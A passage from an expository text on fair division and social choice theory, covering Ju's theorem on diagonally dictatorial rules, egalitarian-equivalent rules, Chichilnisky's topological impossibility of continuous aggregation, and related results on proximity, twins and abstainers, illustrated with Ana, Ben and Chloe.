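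If p had to be below 1 or above 2, Ana could be the favoured person in the lower range and Ben in the upper one. Ju notes that in general each connected part of a domain may have its own favoured person.

A rule of this kind fails the usual tests of fairness, three of which Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, defines for economies like this one:

- Equal treatment of equals: people with the same preference get bundles that they find equally good.
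- No-envy: nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own.
- The equal-division lower bound: everyone finds their bundle at least as good as an equal share of every good.

If Ana gets everything, Ben would rather have her bundle or half of each good. A single profile in which both have the same preferences therefore violates all three conditions. Ju concludes that no efficient and continuous rule satisfies any of them, and considers this too much to give up for continuity.

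The corollary holds on every domain that contains the linear preferences. A rule for a larger domain must still divide the goods when everyone has linear preferences, and the same proof applies to those profiles.

### More than two people

With a third person, Ana's gain need not be Ben's loss, so the picture of the square no longer covers every case, but the same idea still works. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same linear preference, Ana has some apples and Ben has some bread. If Ana's valuation of apples falls by a tiny amount, then by continuity the new division is close to the old one, so Ana still has some apples and Ben still has some bread. But Ana now values apples slightly less than Ben does, so they can both gain by swapping, whatever Chloe has. This contradicts the assumption that the rule is efficient.

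Two people with the same linear preference can therefore never hold different goods. If Ana has any apples, Ben has either only apples or nothing. Ju proves this by following the pair's combined bundle as one person's preference changes, first in one direction and then in the other.

Now suppose everyone has the same preference and Ana has some apples. Nobody else can have any bread, so Ana has all of it. Because she has bread, nobody else can have any apples, so she has everything. The same argument works with more than two goods. With n people there are n such outcomes, one for each possible recipient, so connectedness again implies that the same person receives everything at every profile of identical preferences.

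### How the favoured person becomes a dictator

When preferences differ, a diagonally dictatorial rule may treat people quite well. Ju shows that this is no longer possible if the rule must also be veto-proof, a weak condition on lying. A rule is veto-proof if nobody who receives nothing, the worst outcome here, can get a better outcome by misreporting. Strategy-proofness is far more demanding, since a veto-proof rule may still let someone who receives a tiny amount get much more by lying.

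When there are only two people, Ana and Ben, Ben gets nothing if he has the same preference as Ana. If any other report got him something, he could gain by lying, so he gets nothing whatever he reports. This holds for every preference Ana could have, so Ana always gets everything.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have the same preference and Ana gets everything. If only Ben's preference changes, he still gets nothing, because otherwise someone with his old preference could get something by reporting the new one. All the goods go to Ana and Chloe, who still have the same preference, so one of them gets everything. As Ben's report moves gradually away from Ana's preference, switching the recipient from Ana to Chloe would require a jump in the allocation, which continuity rules out. Ana therefore still gets everything.

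Next, Chloe's preference changes as well. If she reported Ana's preference, only Ben would differ from Ana, and Chloe would get nothing, as before. Veto-proofness then implies that she gets nothing with her new preference either. Ben gets nothing for the same reason, so Ana still gets everything. For larger groups, Ju repeats the argument, each time letting one more person differ from Ana. So when preferences are linear, only dictatorial rules are efficient, continuous and veto-proof. Every strategy-proof rule is veto-proof, so the result also holds with strategy-proofness in place of veto-proofness.

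On larger domains this proof covers only the linear profiles. To extend it to the others, Ju assumes non-bossiness and strengthens veto-proofness, so that nobody who gets less than the whole stock by telling the truth can get all of it by lying. Suppose Ana gets everything at a linear profile, and Ben's preference is then replaced with a nonlinear one. Ben still gets nothing, and by non-bossiness nobody else's share changes. The same is true when Chloe's preference is replaced. Finally, if Ana got less than everything after her own preference was replaced, she could report her old one and get everything, which the stronger condition forbids. With two people, non-bossiness is unnecessary because Ana gets whatever Ben does not. Some impossibility theorems for exchange reach similar conclusions without continuity.

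### Dropping one condition at a time

Ju gives three examples, each for three people and two goods, to show that the theorem needs all its conditions.

Without continuity, the rule can give everything to Ana if Chloe's p is at least 1 and everything to Ben otherwise. This is efficient, because any change would take something from the person who has everything. It is also strategy-proof, because Chloe always gets nothing and the other two have no influence. But the entire stock goes from Ben to Ana when Chloe's p reaches 1, so she is in much the same position as the executor who decides between two heirs.

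Without veto-proofness, the favoured person can share the goods when preferences differ. If Ana values apples more than Ben and Chloe do, she gets all the apples and part of the bread, and they split the remaining bread equally. Her share of the bread is the higher of Ben's and Chloe's values of p, divided by her own. If Ana values apples less than both of them, the rule does the same with the goods reversed. In all other cases she gets everything. When Ana's p is 2 and the others' are both 1, she gets all the apples and half the bread, while Ben and Chloe get a quarter of the bread each. As the higher of the other two values approaches Ana's, her share of the bread approaches one, so the allocation does not jump. But if the true values are 2 for Ana, 3 for Ben and 1 for Chloe, Ana's value is in the middle and Ben gets nothing. By reporting 1 instead of 3, he gets a quarter of the bread.

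If efficiency isn't required, a rule can give everyone a third of each good, whatever they report. This rule is continuous and strategy-proof, and it satisfies all three fairness criteria, but it leaves any gains from trade unrealized. Other continuous and strategy-proof rules are less rigid. Ju cites a 1995 result by Yves Sprumont that, for two people and two goods with homothetic preferences, every such rule lets one fixed person pick their favourite bundle from a fixed, strictly convex set.

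### A band of unfair profiles

Diagonal dictatorship affects few profiles. If we plot Ana's preference against Ben's, the profiles where their preferences are identical form a line, which has no area. Ju observes that an efficient and continuous rule may therefore behave well at nearly all profiles, and describes such a rule in a footnote.

If Ana's and Ben's weights on apples and bread are farther apart than some small distance, such as 0.01, Ana gets the efficient bundle that she finds exactly as good as half of everything. For example, suppose her weights are (0.6, 0.4) and Ben's are (0.5, 0.5). Ana gets 0.833 kilos of apples, which are worth 0.5 to her, the same as half of everything. Ben gets the other 0.167 kilos and all the bread, which are worth about 0.583 to him, compared with 0.5 for half of everything. Both do at least as well as under equal division.

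If the preferences are less than 0.01 apart, Ana's bundle moves along the edges of the square towards (1, 1) as the gap shrinks. It follows the bottom and right edges if she values apples more than Ben does, and the left and top edges if she values them less. Both routes end at (1, 1), so the rule is continuous even where the preferences coincide. If each person's weight on apples is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, only about 1.4% of profiles lie in this band, where Ben may be worse off than under equal division, and we can make the band as thin as we like.

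However, a thinner band makes the rule steeper. Ben gets nothing when the preferences are identical, but just outside the band he must get something as good as half of everything. If his weights are equal, that takes at least a kilo of goods in total. So at least a kilo must move from Ana to Ben as her preference changes by 0.01, or by 0.001 if the band is ten times thinner. The same is true of any efficient and continuous rule that respects the equal-division lower bound outside such a band, as long as Ana is the favoured person. Like the steep thermostat rule, this is hardly better than a jump, because an error of 0.01 in Ana's preference can leave Ben with nothing.

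### Preferences without straight lines

The proof depends on how the set of efficient divisions changes when two identical preferences become slightly different. With linear preferences, every division in the square is efficient when the preferences are identical, but only those on two edges are efficient once the preferences differ even slightly. This jump does not occur with strictly convex preferences, under which people always prefer a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one.

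Suppose Ana and Ben have identical Cobb-Douglas utilities. The efficient divisions are those in which each person holds equal amounts of apples and bread, so they form the diagonal of the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If apples become slightly more important to Ana, the efficient divisions form a curve just below the diagonal. If apples become slightly less important to her, the curve is just above it. As her preference returns to Ben's, both curves approach the entire diagonal, so the limits from the two sides now share every point on it, including (0.5, 0.5), not just the corners. Thomson notes that for two people with strictly monotonic and strictly convex preferences, the efficient divisions generally form such a curve between the corners.

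Ju's example of a continuous and efficient rule on the Cobb-Douglas domain is the Walrasian rule, which selects the outcome of a competitive market. Suppose Ana and Ben each start with half of the apples and half of the bread, and each spends a fixed fraction of their budget on apples, as people with Cobb-Douglas utilities do. If that fraction is 0.5 for both, they don't trade. If Ana's rises to 0.51, she ends up with about 0.505 kilos of apples and 0.495 kilos of bread. If they both had linear preferences and her p rose from 1 to 1.01, she would end up with all the apples and no bread.

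When strictly convex preferences are close to linear, though, even a continuous rule can give very different bundles to people with nearly identical preferences. In a standard family of utility functions, a parameter σ measures how easily a person substitutes one good for another. It is 1 for Cobb-Douglas utilities and grows without limit as the indifference curves straighten. Suppose that with equal amounts of both goods, Ana would trade at a rate of 1.01 kilos of bread per kilo of apples, and Ben at 1.01 kilos of apples per kilo of bread. The Walrasian rule from equal division then gives Ana 1.01^σ times as many kilos of apples as of bread. She gets 0.5025 kilos of apples if σ is 1, about 0.73 kilos if σ is 100, and practically the whole kilo if σ is 1,000. No single Lipschitz bound covers all these cases.

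The same conflict arises if indifference curves may have even a short straight stretch. Ju proves that with two goods, every efficient and continuous rule on the homothetic domain is diagonally dictatorial. The proof uses preferences whose indifference curves are straight only for bundles that contain the goods in nearly the same proportions as the total stock. When identical people have such preferences, the argument for linear preferences applies within that stretch. As the stretch narrows, these preferences can come arbitrarily close to any homothetic preference, so continuity requires the same all-or-nothing division for identical people whose indifference curves have no straight stretch.

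This step depends on exact continuity, which rules out a jump of a few grams just as it rules out a jump of half a kilo. Suppose the stretch covers bundles with at least 99 grams of one good for every 100 grams of the other, and Ana and Ben start from equal halves. If Ana's valuation of apples within the stretch rises even slightly, the allocation jumps to the end of the stretch, with about 2.5 grams of bread traded for 2.5 grams of apples.

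### A fair rule for strictly convex preferences

Ju left open whether efficiency, continuity and fairness are compatible when people may have any continuous, strictly monotonic and strictly convex preferences. They are compatible for two of the three fairness criteria, because a rule that Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler introduced in the 1970s satisfies all the requirements. As Thomson describes it, the idea is to make everyone indifferent between their own bundle and a common reference bundle. If the reference bundle is a fraction t of the total stock, the rule selects the division that gives everyone a bundle at least as good as t times the stock for the largest possible t.

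Since equal division is always possible, t is at least 1/n, so the rule satisfies the equal-division lower bound. It is also efficient, because if one person could gain without anyone else losing, that person could share a little of the gain with everybody, and t could rise.

Only one division reaches the largest t. If two did, everyone could take the average of their two bundles. By strict convexity, anyone whose bundles differed would strictly prefer the average to t times the stock and could give some of it to the others, which would allow a larger t. Uniqueness also implies equal treatment of equals. If Ana and Ben have the same preference, swapping their bundles yields another division that reaches t. Since only one division does, their bundles must be the same.

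Uniqueness also makes the rule continuous under closed convergence. Take a sequence of profiles that converges to some profile, and let t* be the largest fraction at the limit profile. The fractions along the sequence cannot converge to anything above t*, since the corresponding divisions would then have a limit in which everyone reaches a fraction larger than t*. They cannot converge to anything below t* either, because everyone at the limit profile strictly prefers their bundle to any smaller fraction of the stock, and closed convergence implies that people late in the sequence also prefer that bundle. The fractions therefore converge to t*. Every limit of the selected divisions reaches t*, and because only one division does, the selected divisions converge to it.

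The argument fails for linear preferences because the division that achieves the largest t may not be unique. When Ana and Ben both have p = 1, the largest t is a half, and every division that gives each of them one kilo in total achieves it. None of these divisions matches the limits from both sides.

Thomson shows that the rule is envy-free with two people and convex preferences, but that with three or more people it may give one person more of every good than another. The proof above therefore doesn't settle whether a continuous and efficient rule can be envy-free in larger groups.

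### Bundles that jump while welfare does not

Linear preferences are often used in practice, although Ju describes them as artificial and few people value every additional kilo of bread equally. According to *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016), tens of thousands of people have used websites that divide goods on the basis of linear preferences. On one of these, Spliddit, each visitor distributes 1,000 points over the objects. Two heirs who spread their points evenly report identical preferences, so profiles with identical preferences are not as rare as their lack of area suggests.

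Bogomolnaia and colleagues study the competitive rule with equal incomes, which one of these sites uses. It is the Walrasian rule from equal division. The rule is efficient and envy-free, so with linear preferences the bundles it assigns must jump. *Continuity Properties of Equilibrium Prices and Allocations in Linear Fisher Markets* (Megiddo and Vazirani, 2007) gives a simple example. Ana and Ben have one unit of money each. Ana values both goods at 1 per kilo, while Ben values apples at 1 and bread at u. If u is below 1, Ana gets all the bread and Ben all the apples. If u is exactly 1, any division that gives each of them a kilo in total is an equilibrium. If u is above 1, Ana gets all the apples and Ben all the bread.

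Both people's utilities, however, change continuously. Ana's is 1 throughout, and Ben's is 1 until u reaches 1 and equals u from then on. Megiddo and Vazirani prove that equilibrium prices and utilities always vary continuously in such markets, because the equilibrium utilities maximise a weighted product of everyone's utilities and only one feasible combination of utilities does so. If the valuations are fixed and only the amounts of money change, the set of equilibrium allocations also varies continuously, so the jumps in the bundles come from changes in valuations.

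With linear preferences over goods, a rule can be efficient, treat identical people equally, be envy-free and satisfy welfare continuity. Ju's theorem rules this out only if we also require the bundles to vary continuously. However, the welfare that varies continuously is computed from people's reports, and Bogomolnaia and colleagues point out that the websites deliberately ignore complementarities between objects. If Ben wants a pair of armchairs to go with the dining table, a jump in his bundle that leaves his reported utility unchanged may still matter to him.

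Welfare continuity does not always resolve the conflict either. Bogomolnaia and colleagues also consider the division of bads, such as household chores. The competitive rule sets a wage for each chore and requires everyone to earn the same income. Suppose Ana dislikes cooking three times as much as cleaning, Ben dislikes cleaning three times as much as cooking, and Chloe dislikes both equally. If the wages are equal, Ana does two thirds of the cleaning, Ben does two thirds of the cooking, and Chloe does the rest. If cleaning pays twice as much as cooking, Ana and Chloe each do half the cleaning and Ben does all the cooking. This is also an equilibrium, as is the mirror image, in which cooking pays twice as much as cleaning. A similar example with eleven people and ten chores has 1,023 competitive divisions.

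Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that with at least four people and at least two chores, no efficient and envy-free rule makes people's burdens vary continuously with their dislikes, a property called welfare continuity. Their proof uses the fact that the efficient and envy-free divisions can form several separate pieces; there are three in some problems with four people. If the piece that contains the rule's choice disappears as people's dislikes change, the rule has to jump to another.

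When dividing chores, continuity and efficiency are compatible with equal treatment but conflict with no-envy. The egalitarian rule gives everyone the same fraction of the burden they would bear if they did all the chores themselves. It is efficient, its burdens vary continuously, and people with the same dislikes bear the same burden. Bogomolnaia and colleagues therefore consider it more practical than the competitive rule for chores, although they prefer the competitive rule for goods.

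Indivisible goods make the problem harder because no one can be compensated with small amounts. *Algorithmic Stability in Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods Among Two Agents* (Menon, 2020) proposes a stability condition under which small mistakes in reported utilities should not cause large changes in how well off people are. Even with two people, no rule can satisfy the exact version of this condition along with a weak notion of fairness and approximate efficiency. Menon therefore relaxes stability and gives an algorithm that is approximately stable and efficient, and that guarantees each person at least what they could secure by splitting the goods into two bundles and taking the worse one.

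## How does the shape of the set of preferences rule out continuous aggregation?

When a rule divides goods, continuity conflicts with equal treatment only because the rule must also be efficient. Graciela Chichilnisky found a conflict that does not involve efficiency, for rules that combine individual preferences into a group preference. Such a rule is unanimous if the group adopts a preference whenever everyone reports it. Chichilnisky (1982), in *Social Aggregation Rules and Continuity*, proves that no such rule for smooth preferences is continuous, anonymous and unanimous, even if everyone's preference is linear. Chichilnisky (1980), in *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences*, attributes the difficulty partly to the topology of the set of preferences, meaning here its shape.

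### Preferences as directions

Ana and Ben are choosing a spot for their tent in a large round field. Ana cares only about how far east the spot is, and Ben only about how far north, with farther being better for both. Both preferences are linear, so a single direction describes each person's whole ranking. If we measure directions in degrees anticlockwise from east, Ana reports 0 and Ben reports 90, while west is 180 and south is 270. The possible reports form a circle, on which 359 is as close to 0 as 1 is.

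Chichilnisky describes more complicated preferences in a similar way. At each point, an arrow of length one shows the direction that improves things fastest for the person, at a right angle to their indifference curve. The distance between two preferences is the largest gap between their arrows at any point. Since all arrows have the same length, they don't show how strongly anyone feels.

An obvious way to combine two directions is to bisect the shorter arc between them, which gives 45 for reports of 0 and 90. This rule is anonymous and unanimous, but the group's direction jumps between north and south when Ana and Ben want exactly opposite things. If Ana stays at 0, the group's direction rises towards 90 as Ben's report rises towards 180, and falls towards 270 as his report falls towards 180.

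Other rules avoid this jump but have a different defect:

- **Averaging the two numbers** moves the jump to the east. With Ana at 0, the group's direction is 0.5 if Ben reports 1, but 179.5 if he reports 359. The group then heads west even though both people want to go almost due east.
- **Adding the two numbers** is continuous and anonymous, but if both people report north (90), the group heads west (180).
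- **A weighted sum of the two arrows**, which Lauwers describes, is continuous and unanimous but not anonymous. Ana's weight is the distance between the arrowheads, and Ben's is two minus that distance. With Ana at 0, the group's direction is about 9 if Ben reports 10, 22.5 if he reports 90, and 0 if he reports 180.

### Counting turns

Suppose Ben's report stays fixed while Ana's turns once anticlockwise. Under a continuous rule, the group's direction changes without jumps, and it ends where it began because Ana's report does. It therefore makes a whole number of turns, called the winding number. This number is 1 for one anticlockwise turn, −1 for one clockwise turn, and 0 if the group's direction only swings back and forth.

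Ana's winding number does not depend on Ben's report. As his report changes gradually, her winding number can change only gradually, and because it is always a whole number, it cannot change at all.

We can also let both reports turn together. For the continuous rules considered so far, the winding numbers are as follows.

| Rule | Ana turns | Ben turns | Both turn together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always east | 0 | 0 | 0 |
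| Ana's direction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted sum of the arrows | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is always the sum of the other two. Suppose both people start at east, and Ana turns once while Ben waits, then Ben turns once while Ana waits. The number of turns the group's direction makes is the sum of the two winding numbers. Ben's turn can then be moved gradually earlier until he and Ana turn together. Each of these schedules begins and ends with both people at east, so the group's direction always makes a whole number of turns. Since the schedules change gradually, that number stays the same.

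If the rule is anonymous, Ana and Ben have the same winding number, k, so when they both turn their reports once around the circle together, the group's direction turns 2k times. If the rule is also unanimous, the group's direction matches their common report and turns exactly once. No whole number k satisfies 2k = 1, so every continuous rule must violate anonymity or unanimity. With n people the equation is nk = 1, which also has no whole-number solution when n is at least two.

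The same proof works in three or more dimensions. The directions then form a sphere, and Lauwers replaces the winding number with the degree, which counts how many times the outcome wraps around the sphere when one person's report covers the sphere once.

The impossibility still holds when more complicated rankings are allowed. If some rule worked for all smooth preferences, we could apply it to linear reports only and look at the group's arrow at the centre of the field. This would give a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule for directions, which does not exist. For the same reason, the exact topology on preferences matters little. Lauwers reports an observation by Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal that the result only requires the topology to make linear preferences close when their directions are close.

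### One person with all the influence

Without anonymity, the winding numbers under a unanimous rule still add up to one, so at least one person's is not zero. As that person's reported direction turns full circle while the others' reports stay fixed, the outcome makes at least one full turn and passes through every direction. That person can therefore make the group adopt any direction, whatever the others report.

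The Pareto condition restricts the rule further by requiring the group to prefer one alternative to another whenever everyone does. If Ana reports 0 and Ben reports 170, the group's direction must then lie on the arc between 0 and 170. As Ben's report approaches 180 from below, the limit of the group's direction lies on the northern half of the circle, and as it approaches from above, the limit lies on the southern half. Continuity requires the two limits to be equal, and the halves share only east and west. When Ana and Ben want opposite things, the group must therefore adopt one person's direction, much as one person must receive all the goods when linear preferences coincide.

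Lauwers proves that for any number of people, a continuous rule that satisfies the Pareto condition gives exactly one person a winding number of one and everybody else zero. Baigent (2010), in *Topological theories of social choice*, lists the existence of such a "strategic manipulator" among the field's main results. This person may have less power in practice than the term suggests. Ana is the strategic manipulator under the weighted sum of arrows, but when Ben's report is 10 degrees from hers, the group's direction is much closer to his.

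### Sets of preferences without holes

The circle rules out continuous aggregation because it has a hole. A set is contractible if all its points can move continuously to a single point without leaving the set. The set of temperatures from 10 to 30 degrees is contractible, since every point can slide to 20. The circle is not contractible, because its points cannot all move to a single point without tearing the circle.

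Chichilnisky and Heal's *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox* (1983) proves that a set of preferences admits continuous, anonymous and unanimous rules exactly when it is contractible. In Lauwers's statement of the theorem, admitting such rules means having one for every number of people, and the set must meet two regularity conditions. A continuous path within the set must join any two preferences, and the set must consist of points, line segments, discs and higher-dimensional balls glued together, with finitely many pieces of each dimension.

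If the set of preferences is convex, averaging the reports is a continuous aggregation rule. If the set is not convex but is contractible, we can enlarge it to a convex set, take the average there, and bring the result back with a continuous map that leaves the original preferences unchanged. For example, directions from 0 to 90 degrees form a quarter of a circle. The average of the arrows for 0 and 90 degrees is a shorter arrow inside the circle, and stretching it to length one gives 45 degrees.

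The converse extends the argument about turns. If a set has a hole, some loop of preferences goes round it once. If the rule exists for n people, this loop must amount to n copies of another loop. That is impossible when n = 2, because a loop that goes round once is not two copies of another loop. Lauwers's proof also deals with higher-dimensional holes, and with loops that cancel out after several rounds.

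Weinberger (2001), in *On the Topological Social Choice Problem*, shows that a connected set made of finitely many pieces is contractible if a rule exists for just one group size, such as five people. Without the finiteness condition, some sets that are not contractible admit rules for any number of people.

### What restricting the domain achieves

The theorem explains why the median and the average work for the housemates' thermostat, where the set of preferences is an interval of ideal temperatures. Chichilnisky and Heal present contractibility as a generalisation of several earlier restrictions under which majority voting works well, including single-peakedness, meaning that people like an alternative less the farther it is from their ideal in either direction.

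Linear preferences over apples and bread also form a contractible set if everyone wants more of both, since they correspond to directions from 0 to 90 degrees. Ana and Ben can therefore have a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule for ranking bundles jointly. The problem in dividing the goods arises instead because the set of efficient divisions changes suddenly when their preferences coincide.

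Le Breton, Trannoy and Uriarte (1985), in *Topological Aggregation of Inequality Preorders*, give an example in which an ethical principle restricts preferences. People rank income distributions by how equal they are, and everyone accepts that transfers from richer to poorer people reduce inequality. For each distribution, each person identifies an equally unequal one in which one individual gets a certain share and the rest split the remainder equally. The group averages the shares its members chose for that individual.

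Suppose three people receive 50, 30 and 20 euros. Ana judges inequality by the Gini index, which depends on the gaps between people's incomes, and finds this distribution as unequal as one that gives one person 53.3 euros and the others 23.3 each. Ben uses the variance and finds it as unequal as one that gives one person 51.0 euros and splits the rest equally. The group averages 53.3 and 51.0 to get about 52.2, and ranks all distributions by averages calculated this way. This rule is continuous, anonymous and unanimous, even though it uses only people's rankings.

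However, a contractible domain doesn't guarantee a sensible rule. If nobody may report due west, the remaining directions form a circle with one point missing, which is contractible. Lauwers reports that Heal interprets this as limited agreement, since everybody agrees not to go in one direction, but considers the interpretation hard to extend to contractible sets in general.

On this domain we can number the directions from −180 to 180, leaving out the endpoints, and take the average. If both people report 179.9, the group's direction is 179.9. If Ben instead reports −179.9, which is only 0.2 degrees away, the average is 0, so the group heads east although both people want to go almost due west. The rule is still continuous because the jump would occur only at due west, which nobody is allowed to report.

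Under every other continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule on the circle without due west, some tiny changes in preferences also change the outcome sharply. If one of these rules were uniformly continuous, we could extend it to due west by taking limits. The extended rule would be continuous, anonymous and unanimous on the whole circle, which is impossible. Excluding a single direction therefore makes the axioms compatible, but small errors in preferences can still have large effects on the outcome.

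The theorem is also less restrictive if the group needs only a spot for the tent and not a ranking of all spots. Ana's favourite spot is on the eastern edge of the field, and Ben's might be on the western edge. The spot halfway between their favourites varies continuously with their reports, and if they agree, it is the one they both want. This works because the outcome may lie anywhere in the field, which has no hole. The halfway spot can be inefficient, though, since with reports of 0 and 90 both people would rather be closer to the north-eastern edge.

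### A finite number of rankings

Chichilnisky's theorem is about a continuum of alternatives, whereas continuity excludes nothing when there are only three candidates. In 1987 Nicholas Baigent proposed a substitute, proximity preservation, which compares distances. As Huang (2004) states it in *Is proximity preservation rational in social choice theory?*, a rule preserves proximity if, of any two profiles, the one closer to a given profile never leads to an outcome farther from the given profile's outcome. The distance between two profiles is the sum of the distances between each person's old and new preferences.

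Baigent proved that no anonymous and unanimous rule preserves proximity. *Anonymity, ordinal preference proximity and imposed social choices* (Eckert and Lane, 2002) gives a short proof, which works as follows for two people. Suppose Ana reports a and Ben reports b. If they swap reports, the outcome stays the same by anonymity. If only Ana changes her report, to b, the new profile is closer to the original than the swapped one is, because Ben's report hasn't changed. A rule that preserves proximity must therefore keep the outcome the same. By the same reasoning, the outcome stays the same if only Ben changes his report, to a. So the rule selects the same outcome when both report a as when both report b, which contradicts unanimity. Eckert and Lane show that, for any number of people, an anonymous rule that preserves proximity must give the same outcome at every profile.

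Their version does not add up distances across people, because that would involve comparing how much different people's preferences change. It assumes only that a profile is farther away if someone's preference has moved more and nobody's has moved less.

Proximity preservation is a much stronger condition than continuity, and even averaging temperatures violates it. If Ana reports 18 and Ben reports 22, the average is 20. If Ben alone moves to 23, the average becomes 20.5. If both instead move to 20, each has moved farther than in the first case, but the average is still 20. With three people, dictatorship also violates the condition, because a small change by the dictator affects the outcome while large changes by the other two don't. Huang proves that with three or more people the condition is incompatible with unanimity alone, and that no nontrivial rule for combining several real numbers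 into one satisfies it. Huang therefore doubts that the condition is a natural requirement, and these examples support that doubt. Baigent's theorem is better evidence against proximity preservation than against continuous aggregation.

*A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (Fang, 2026) connects finite rankings to Chichilnisky's theorem without measuring distances. Apart from total indifference, three alternatives have six strict rankings and six with one tie. The ranking "a and b tied, then c" lies between "a, b, c" and "b, a, c", and the twelve rankings form a circle when arranged in this way.

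Fang replaces continuity with face-monotonicity, which requires that if people turn some of their strict comparisons into ties, the group's ranking may lose strict comparisons but may not gain or reverse any. Fang proves that a unanimous, anonymous and face-monotonic rule can exist only if each connected part of the domain is contractible, which excludes the full circle. If the alternatives lie on a line with b in the middle, single-peaked rankings never put b alone in last place, so they occupy only an arc of the circle. Fang constructs a rule for them. It is still unknown whether contractibility is always sufficient in the finite setting.

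Total indifference is excluded because it would fill the hole in the circle. Any ranking becomes total indifference when all its comparisons are turned into ties, so total indifference would sit in the middle. There would then be a simple rule for all thirteen rankings. The rule merges neighbouring levels in people's rankings only as far as necessary to make the rankings identical. For "a, b, c" and "b, a, c", the outcome is a tie between a and b, with c last. For two opposite rankings, the group is indifferent between all the alternatives.

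### Total indifference as an outcome

The same solution could apply to the tent. If Ana wants to go east and Ben west, the group could declare all spots equally good. With this addition, the bisector rule is anonymous and unanimous, and it is continuous if north and south both count as arbitrarily close to total indifference.

A second theorem in Chichilnisky's 1982 paper extends the impossibility to groups that may be indifferent among all options. If total indifference is isolated from the circle of preference directions, a continuous rule cannot assign it to any profile of directions. Those profiles form a connected set, so their outcomes must either all be total indifference or all lie on the circle, and unanimity requires some to lie on the circle.

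Le Breton and Uriarte objected in 1990 that this depends entirely on the topology. In the alternative they proposed, as Lauwers describes it, every sequence of preferences converges to total indifference. The bisector rule that returns indifference for opposite reports is then continuous, but the constant sequence "north, north, north, ..." converges both to north and to total indifference. Le Breton and Uriarte also showed that Chichilnisky's own topology for the enlarged set does not separate some preferences from each other.

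They also criticized an earlier reformulation by Baigent, which treats profiles as identical if they differ only in who reports which preference. They called Baigent's statement of the theorem incorrect, and Baigent and P. Huang (1990) defended that statement in *Topological Social Choice: Reply to Le Breton and Uriarte*. (P. Huang is not the Wu-Hsiung Huang who wrote about proximity.) Lauwers concludes that the reformulation and the original approach lead to the same results.

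Huang (2009), in *Is a continuous rational social aggregation impossible on continuum spaces?*, allows singular preferences, which have thick indifference sets, as well as linear ones. Total indifference is the extreme case of a singular preference. Huang first turns each ranking into a utility function. In the tent example, a person's utility for a spot is essentially the share of the field that they like less. The group's utility is the average of the individual utilities. Huang proves that this average varies continuously with the profile, is anonymous, and satisfies the Pareto condition. For general preferences, the construction has to correct for the thick indifference sets, because otherwise the utilities could jump.

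If Ana reports 0 and Ben 179, their average utility ranges from about 0.494 at the southern edge of the field to 0.506 at the northern edge. If Ben reports 180, it is 0.5 everywhere. If he reports 181, it is highest at the southern edge. The group's utility function changes very little, but the ranking it represents changes from "north is best" through indifference to "south is best". Huang concludes that the discontinuity arises only when we discard the utilities and keep the ranking, and has nothing to do with aggregation.

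The ranking also becomes continuous if we adopt the topology on group preferences that matches closeness of utility functions. But every ranking then counts as arbitrarily close to total indifference, as it does under the topology that Schenone studied. In Huang's example, the ranking in which more is better would have to converge both to itself and to total indifference. Huang defends this by arguing that a mechanism for aggregating preferences can respond to much finer differences than individuals can, so closeness may mean something different for groups than for their members. He leaves open whether the topology is acceptable.

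The method provides little protection against errors in the reports. If Ben's true direction is 179.9 degrees and a clerk writes down 180.1, the group reverses its ranking of the northern and southern edges, and if it has to choose one spot, it moves its tent across the whole field. Huang's result that continuous choice maps exist doesn't prevent this, because these maps may select many alternatives at once. At exactly opposite reports, they select the entire field. The averaged utility is more helpful because it shows that the group hardly cares which edge it gets, although that depends on how the method assigns utilities to rankings.

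Chen and Huang (2017), in *Existence Theorems of Continuous Social Aggregation for Infinite Discrete Alternatives*, obtain the same results with simpler mathematics when the alternatives form an infinite list. They give the alternatives weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and define a person's utility for an alternative as the total weight of all those the person likes no better than it. For utilities that already express strength of preference, Chichilnisky's *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences* shows that continuous, anonymous and unanimous rules exist with infinite discrete sets of alternatives but not with finitely many.

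### Twins and abstainers

The circle also causes difficulties for rules that are neither anonymous nor unanimous. Chèze (2016), in *Topological aggregation, the Twin Paradox and the No Show Paradox*, considers two conditions on continuous rules for directions. The Twin Condition requires that when one person adopts another's report, for example when Ben switches to Ana's, the group's direction moves closer to Ana's, unless it already coincides with hers. The Participation Condition requires that anyone who joins the group brings its direction closer to their own, again unless the two already coincide. If this condition fails, someone may do better by staying away, which voting theorists call the no-show paradox.

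Chèze proves that with three or more people no continuous rule satisfies the Twin Condition. Suppose Ben switches to Ana's report and the group's direction is then exactly opposite to theirs. No direction is farther from theirs, so the switch cannot have brought the group closer, and the condition fails. Under a rule that satisfies the condition, the group's direction is therefore never opposite to a report that Ana and Ben share. If Ana and Ben turn together through a full circle while Chloe's report stays fixed, the group's direction must also turn exactly once, because making more or fewer turns would require it to be opposite to theirs at some point.

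Ana's and Ben's winding numbers thus add up to one, as do Ana's and Chloe's, and Ben's and Chloe's. All three numbers would have to be 1/2, which is impossible because winding numbers are integers. With two people there is no contradiction, and the rule "Ana decides" satisfies the condition. With three people that rule fails, because the outcome doesn't change when Chloe adopts Ben's report.

The Twin Condition is hard to satisfy even when the set of preferences has no hole. If three housemates report 18, 19 and 26 degrees, the average is 21. If the first housemate switches to 19 to match the second, the average rises to about 21.3, which is farther from 19.

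The Participation Condition is more reasonable. Averaging temperatures satisfies it, since a newcomer always pulls the average towards their own report. On the circle, however, Chèze proves by a similar argument that no family of continuous rules, one for each group size, satisfies it. Whatever continuous rules the campers use, there will be some situation where the group's direction differs from the one a newcomer wants, and the newcomer's joining the decision does not bring it any closer.

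## Which location rules are both continuous and strategy-proof?

A location rule asks each person for an ideal point and selects one point for everybody, such as a thermostat setting or the site of a fire station. Strategy-proofness rules out averaging the reports, because people could gain by exaggerating, and leaves medians and some related rules. It also nearly implies continuity. If people care only about the distance from their ideal point, a strategy-proof location rule can be discontinuous only if the set of points it selects from is not convex, for instance because it has a gap.

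### The nearest option

A strategy-proof location rule gives Ana a point in her option set that is nearest to her ideal, since she would otherwise gain by lying. Conversely, any rule that does this for everyone is strategy-proof, because a person's report does not affect their own option set.

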